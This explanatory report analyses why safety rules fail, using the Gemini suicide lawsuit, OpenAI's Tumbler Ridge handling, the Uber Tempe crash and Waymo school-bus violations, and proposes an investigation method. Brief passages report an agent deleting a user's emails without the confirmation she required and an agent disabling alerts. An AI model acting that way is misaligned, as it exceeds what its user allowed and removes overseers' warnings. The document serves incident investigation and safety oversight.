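Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, died by suicide in autumn 2025 after about two months of intense conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reported that his father sued Google in federal court in San Jose on 4 March 2026. The lawsuit also alleges that Gemini drew him into planning violent "missions".

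According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. IBTimes UK describes the flags as "sensitive query" markers, which could indicate self-harm, violence or illegal activity. The complaint also alleges that the flags led to no escalation and that no human reviewed the conversations.

Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* notes that Google did not address the alleged failure of its escalation procedures, which are a different safeguard. If the chatbot had a rule to suggest a hotline and another part of the system had a rule to call in a human reviewer, the hotline rule could have worked every time even if the reviewer rule always failed.

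It isn't clear that the second rule existed. To show that the lack of escalation was a miss, the family would need evidence of a Google policy, in force in autumn 2025, that required someone to review an account after one marker or a certain number of them. If Google used the markers only to compile statistics, for example, the 38 markers would show that it had information it could have acted on, but not that a rule failed to trigger.

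The complaint's wording also does not establish which class of failure occurred. Fortune (2026) quotes it as alleging that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which would be a recognition failure. But if some of the 38 markers were for self-harm, detection worked and the failure came later. It would be an action failure if a policy required a response to those markers. To classify the failure, the family would need to know what each marker meant and which message produced it.

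Google's statement also linked to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. Google released Gemini 3 after Gavalas's death, so this result provides no evidence about the version he used.

In the latest reported step, Google moved to dismiss the case on 15 May 2026. Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

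### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took their own life. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its vice-president for global policy explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to tell the police. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

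At least three rules were involved, with different results. The rule against violent misuse triggered, since the system detected the account and OpenAI banned it.

The second rule was to refer dangerous users to the police. In a statement to 1130 NewsRadio, OpenAI gave the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter describes it as "credible and imminent planning", which may be narrower, since a person can pose an imminent risk without describing a plan. OpenAI says the account did not meet the threshold. If that is right, the rule did not require a referral, and the problem was that the rule was too narrow. If the posts met the threshold but the reviewers misjudged them, it was a recognition failure by people. An investigator would need the posts and the reviewers' exact criteria to determine which occurred.

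OpenAI later loosened those criteria. They now allow for users who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed a target, method or time with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today. This doesn't show that the old rule failed. If anything, it supports OpenAI's explanation, because the rule would require a referral only after the company changed it.

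The new criteria may, however, have been in force before the attack, since the letter dates the work on them to "several months ago". If so, OpenAI had a record of an account that met its current threshold but that it had never referred. This would be a miss only if the new criteria also applied to accounts OpenAI had already banned. O'Leary's phrase "if it were discovered today" suggests that they applied only to new discoveries, and the letter mentions no review of earlier bans.

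The evidence of a miss is clearest for the third rule. OpenAI has a system that is supposed to identify people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violence. It did not identify the attacker's second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name. This was a recognition failure if the system examined the second account but didn't connect it to the first, or a reach failure if it never examined the account. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which it was. It also hasn't disclosed what the attacker used the second account for, so it is impossible to tell whether detecting it would have changed anything.

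O'Leary committed OpenAI to improving this system, setting up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically reassessing the thresholds its automated detection uses. None of these commitments was in force in June 2025.

### An agent that deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported on social media that an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. By her account, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to cause context compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

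If her explanation is right, this was a presence failure, although the rule was one person's instruction rather than company policy. The email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues makes her explanation plausible. To confirm it, someone would need to check that the instruction was missing from the text the model received just before the first deletion.

Her earlier trial was in effect a planted test that was too easy. The inbox was too small to cause compaction, so the trial couldn't test whether the rule would survive it.

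Agents can also interfere with safeguards directly, as in a case that OpenAI reported in autumn 2026, in which an agent disabled alerts.

### What company notices and pleadings can establish

A company's admission is good evidence that a rule failed, because companies rarely invent failures of their own products. Microsoft's advisory establishes that Copilot used labelled emails, and O'Leary's letter establishes that OpenAI missed the second account. Statements that favour the company need more support. OpenAI's judgment that the first account fell below the threshold may be correct, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the posts.

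Admissions also tend to be vague about the size of a failure. Microsoft named the two folders but did not say how many emails were involved, and O'Leary did not say how often banned users return undetected. Such notices show that a miss happened, and sometimes which class it belongs to, but not how common misses are.

Complaints often contain more detail, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to include. Some of their claims are easy to check, such as the Raine family's quotations from the Model Spec, which anyone can compare with the versions OpenAI published. Claims about what happened inside a company's systems remain allegations until the company produces its records or someone testifies. The full chats are also important, because neither a selection of the worst replies nor OpenAI's count of referrals can show what proportion of ChatGPT's replies were right.

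Several complaints that make the same claim may not be independent evidence for it. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints have the same lawyers and contain large identical passages.

A court ruling may not settle whether a rule failed, either. When a US judge considers a motion to dismiss, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling on Google's motion in the Gavalas case could depend on whether a chatbot's output is a product, and it won't establish whether Google ignored 38 warnings or whether its safeguards worked.

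Even a trial could leave the question unresolved, because a family can argue that a product was defective without showing that it broke any of its developer's rules. The Raine family's main argument is that OpenAI's rules were themselves dangerous. The lawsuits may be more useful for the documents they make public. Researchers could classify the alleged failures in both cases if they had an internal policy stating what had to follow a self-harm flag and a log of when each flag appeared and who saw it.

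## Identifying an omitted rule in an incident investigation

Press statements and lawsuits rarely establish which rule was in force or where it failed. An investigator with access to the company's records can often find out, if the company kept them. One workable procedure is to gather evidence in five steps and then state a finding.

| Step | Records it needs | Conclusion if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
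| Recover the rules in force at the time | Dated policies, settings and software versions, plus the exact text a language model received | Nobody can show that a rule was required |
| List the rules that applied | Evidence of the event from outside the system, such as an invoice or a video | The demand is unproven |
| Trace each rule through the five stages | Logs of which checks ran, what they received, what they returned and when | Two or more classes remain possible |
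| Replay the event with one factor changed | Saved inputs and a working copy of the old version | The failure's effect on the outcome is uncertain |
| Search for similar silent events | Logs of events that raised no alert, or another organisation's records | The failure may be rare or common |

It helps to recover the rules before studying the harm, because an investigator who starts from the harm can easily think of a rule that would have prevented it but may never have existed. Evidence of the event should come from outside the system because the system's own log may contain the error. For example, if the payment log shows "9,000" with no currency, the investigator needs the invoice to see that the amount was in pounds.

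The investigator checks, in order, whether the rule was present, whether it reached the model, whether the model recognized that it applied, whether it took precedence over conflicting instructions, and whether the model acted on it. The investigator classifies the failure by the earliest stage that failed, but still needs to check the later stages.

A replay tests whether the suspected fault made a difference. Suppose the payments agent paid $14,000 without approval, and the $10,000 approval rule is missing from the text the model received. The investigator restores the rule, changes nothing else and runs the call again, repeating it many times because a language model's output varies between runs. If the agent holds the payment in 19 of 20 runs with the rule and 3 of 20 without it, the omission very probably caused the failure. Chen used this method when he restored a deleted rule to the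 same summary.

The finding should state separately how confident investigators are that the rule was required and that it failed at the stated stage. These confidence levels can differ widely. The chatbot lawsuits, for example, describe unanswered warnings in detail but cite no rule that required a person to step in. If the records fit two classes equally well, the finding should name both.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

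On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies or assign blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

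| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
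| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road, so it usually treated her as a new, stationary object. The software reported no fault during the trip.

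Uber had limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly braking could build up. A situation that needed braking beyond these limits counted as an emergency. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, it braked to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, as it did in Tempe.

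An investigator should take details such as the timing of an alert from the original records, because news accounts can differ from them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software alerted the operator while it was suppressing braking. But the NTSB found that the software gave no alert when the suppression began, so the operator had 0.2 seconds of warning instead of 1.2.

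The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not rank competing commands.

### Rules that failed and rules that did not exist

The crash involved several safeguards, and they belong in different classes.

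| Safeguard | What happened | Class | Was it a required rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator must watch the road and intervene | She looked down for five of the last six seconds | Presence | Yes |
| The software must avoid objects in the car's path | It mispredicted the woman's path until 1.5 seconds before impact | Recognition | Probably |
| The software must respond to an emergency | A built-in delay held back the response for one second | Precedence, if the delay was a separate rule | Doubtful |
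| Volvo's automatic braking | It was off while Uber's software was driving | Presence | Doubtful |
| Operators must take a drug test after a crash | Nobody tested the operator | Unknown | Yes |

The clearest required rule concerns the operator. Under Uber's procedures, she had to monitor the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she wasn't watching the road. This was a presence failure because the monitoring wasn't happening.

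According to the NTSB, the software changed the car's course or speed when an object's *predicted* path crossed the car's. The aim of this rule was to avoid real collisions, so it is better read as creating a demand when the woman started walking into the car's path. On that reading, the software failed to recognize the demand for about four seconds. Read literally, the rule created no demand until the software predicted a conflict, which would exclude all the software's earlier errors.

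The one-second delay was part of Uber's emergency design. Like the payroll exemption in a payments policy, a delay written into a rule makes the rule weaker, and following it isn't a miss. The delay would be a precedence failure only if a separate rule required immediate braking, and nothing in the NTSB's account of the design suggests that one existed. Uber and Volvo had also agreed that Volvo's system would be off in this mode, so an investigator who takes Volvo's original design as the rule will mistakenly find a presence failure.

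The missed drug test counts as a failure to apply a rule because Uber's policy required a test after a crash, even though the omission did not contribute to the crash. To classify the failure, an investigator would need to know whether anyone at Uber remembered the policy that night.

Other safeguards weren't rules at the time of the crash. Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it didn't brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also left Volvo's braking system on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Some of these changes repaired rules that had failed, and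 others added new rules.

### Replaying the crash with one factor changed

About 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at almost 45 mph. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, well under half of Uber's limit. With a correct prediction at that point, the car could therefore have stopped with ordinary braking.

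At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows what different braking rules could still have achieved.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within both of Uber's limits | 31 to 35 mph |
| Brake at once at 7 metres per second squared, with no limit on how fast braking builds up | About 18 mph |
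| Brake at once as hard as the road surface allowed | The car stops just short |

The calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, the last case becomes an impact at about 14 mph. The limits on braking mattered more than the delay. Removing only the delay would have achieved less than any of these changes, because the software braked hard only when it could prevent the collision. It would have sounded the alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier.

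Volvo ran its own simulation of 20 variations of the woman's movements with its safety systems switched on. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB also says the pedestrian function could work only up to 43 mph, and the real car was going slightly faster than that at that moment. The result is good evidence that the system would have helped, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would have prevented the collision.

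The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording.

The records also show that about 23 minutes before the crash, on her first trip round the route, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uber had cameras facing its operators and could have found such lapses on earlier trips, but it rarely reviewed the recordings.

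To find similar software failures, investigators could search the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips on that route for objects whose classification kept changing, including objects the car never came near. This would be much more useful than searching Uber's record of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, because in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the fault to a conflict between two features. One kept the car stopped for a school bus, and the other moved it out of the way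 of priority vehicles, which include school buses.

The feature for priority vehicles already existed when the failures began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus by waiting for it, and drove on. This was a precedence failure and, as with several of the hospital alerts, it came from a change to a different component.

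Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped took priority. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates. The district's total had reached 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026).

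The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a violation on 12 January that had a different cause. The car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

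On these facts, the agent made a recognition error, which a change to the software's priorities could not have prevented. We still don't know whether the agent answered wrongly out of carelessness, because the video was poor, or for some other reason. A trade magazine ran the story under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

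An earlier case in Atlanta may belong to another class. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. This was a reach failure if the signals were hidden from every sensor, but a recognition failure if the sensors picked up enough to identify a bus that was loading children.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The update therefore did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the time since the update, so most incidents could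 fall after the update even if the monthly rate had dropped.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because citations depend on someone recording the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that Austin's cases came to light mainly because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta's depended on witnesses.

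Waymo also said that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record had been perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither claim is a miss rate, which would require a count of the stopped buses the cars encountered.

The NHTSA inquiry was still open in late November. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of its investigation in January 2026. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two further faults. In one, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This resembles the school-bus fault, but that alone doesn't show that the two had the same cause.

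### Hindsight and organisational causes

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This *hindsight bias* makes each change of classification in the Tempe timeline look like a warning. The same software may have reclassified objects just as often on thousands of harmless trips. If so, no one could have predicted the crash from those changes, though discarding the earlier positions was still a fault.

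An investigator can reduce the bias by asking a colleague who doesn't know the outcome to list the applicable rules from the dated policies, and by comparing the event with similar ones that ended well. Knowing the outcome can also make a violation seem minor. Waymo's cars hit nobody while passing the buses, but each violation was a miss whether or not a child was in the road.

Another objection is that naming a failed rule hides the organisation's part in an accident. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to keep them attentive, and traced all three problems to an inadequate safety culture. If the investigation had found only that the operator wasn't looking, Uber could have dismissed her and changed nothing else.

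Classifying the failure helps investigators decide what to ask about the organisation. For a presence failure, they can ask who switched the rule off and who approved that, and for a precedence failure, they can ask who decided the ranking. A class is also easier to test than a broad diagnosis such as "poor safety culture", because a replay can show that it is wrong.

But the objection is partly right, because tracing the rules would not have uncovered Uber's decision to remove the second operator, which broke no rule that the NTSB identified. Koopman raises similar questions about Waymo, such as when a company should stop operating after repeated violations. The Austin schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off times, and Waymo declined. An accurate account of the software conflict does not settle whether Waymo's refusal was reasonable. Investigators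 therefore need to examine missing safeguards and management decisions separately, and a hazard analysis such as STPA is better suited to that than a list of existing rules.

### Which incidents reach an investigator

An investigation begins only if someone reports the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first school-bus inquiry, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The notice came almost four weeks after the first violation that Waymo's own monitoring detected.

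Reporting criteria are also safety rules that can fail to trigger. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria cover whether AI was a cause, whether the subject is in scope, whether the incident is of a kind that always needs escalation, whether it belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether cross-border harm is irreversible, and whether the incident was a serious near miss. The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five would have led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no response.

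One of the three discarded incidents matches the Tumbler Ridge case. The criteria excluded it because AI might have detected the danger but did not cause the attack. "Discarded" here means only that no international response was needed. Still, any screening system that first checks whether AI caused the harm will tend to exclude cases in which a person did the harm and a safety rule failed to stop it.

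Gomez and colleagues conclude that escalation depends on three layers: data, definitions and trigger logic. A trigger can't work if nobody has defined the harm it refers to or collected the necessary data. They found four kinds of blind spot, which they illustrate with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, as both stood in April 2026.

Most of the reporting triggers in both laws require actual harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A safety rule that failed without causing harm would therefore usually go unreported under either law.

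The laws also apply to each incident separately, so they can miss harm that accumulates. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode, and no single image would have met a high threshold. Some triggers are hard to apply. For example, a developer can't easily tell from its data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53 has clearer thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but these exclude many serious incidents.

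The remaining blind spot is harms with no clear beginning or end, which Gomez and colleagues call *standing conditions*. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger that responds to the presence of such harm is always on, while one that waits for a single event never responds.

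One proposal is to monitor harms much as banks track fraud losses. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report when a rate rises above a set tolerance. This would help with harms that grow, but a tolerance based on the usual level would miss a harm whose rate was high from the start, just as charts of how often alerts fire miss hospital alerts that never worked. An absolute limit would avoid this problem, though someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

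The stress test exposes gaps better than it shows how often they matter. The same researchers designed the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results. Their treatment of severity is also hard to follow, because they report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity threshold once they grouped the individual cases, but also that neither reached it in any single category of harm.

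Another obstacle is that companies may not report failures voluntarily if a regulator can fine them (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). In US aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system because it doesn't regulate airlines. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in the nine industries they studied serve both learning and punishment well, and they suggest that AI may need separate systems for each purpose.

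Even outside experts may be unable to tell whether a developer's warnings would appear when needed. In an October 2026 review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's risk report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
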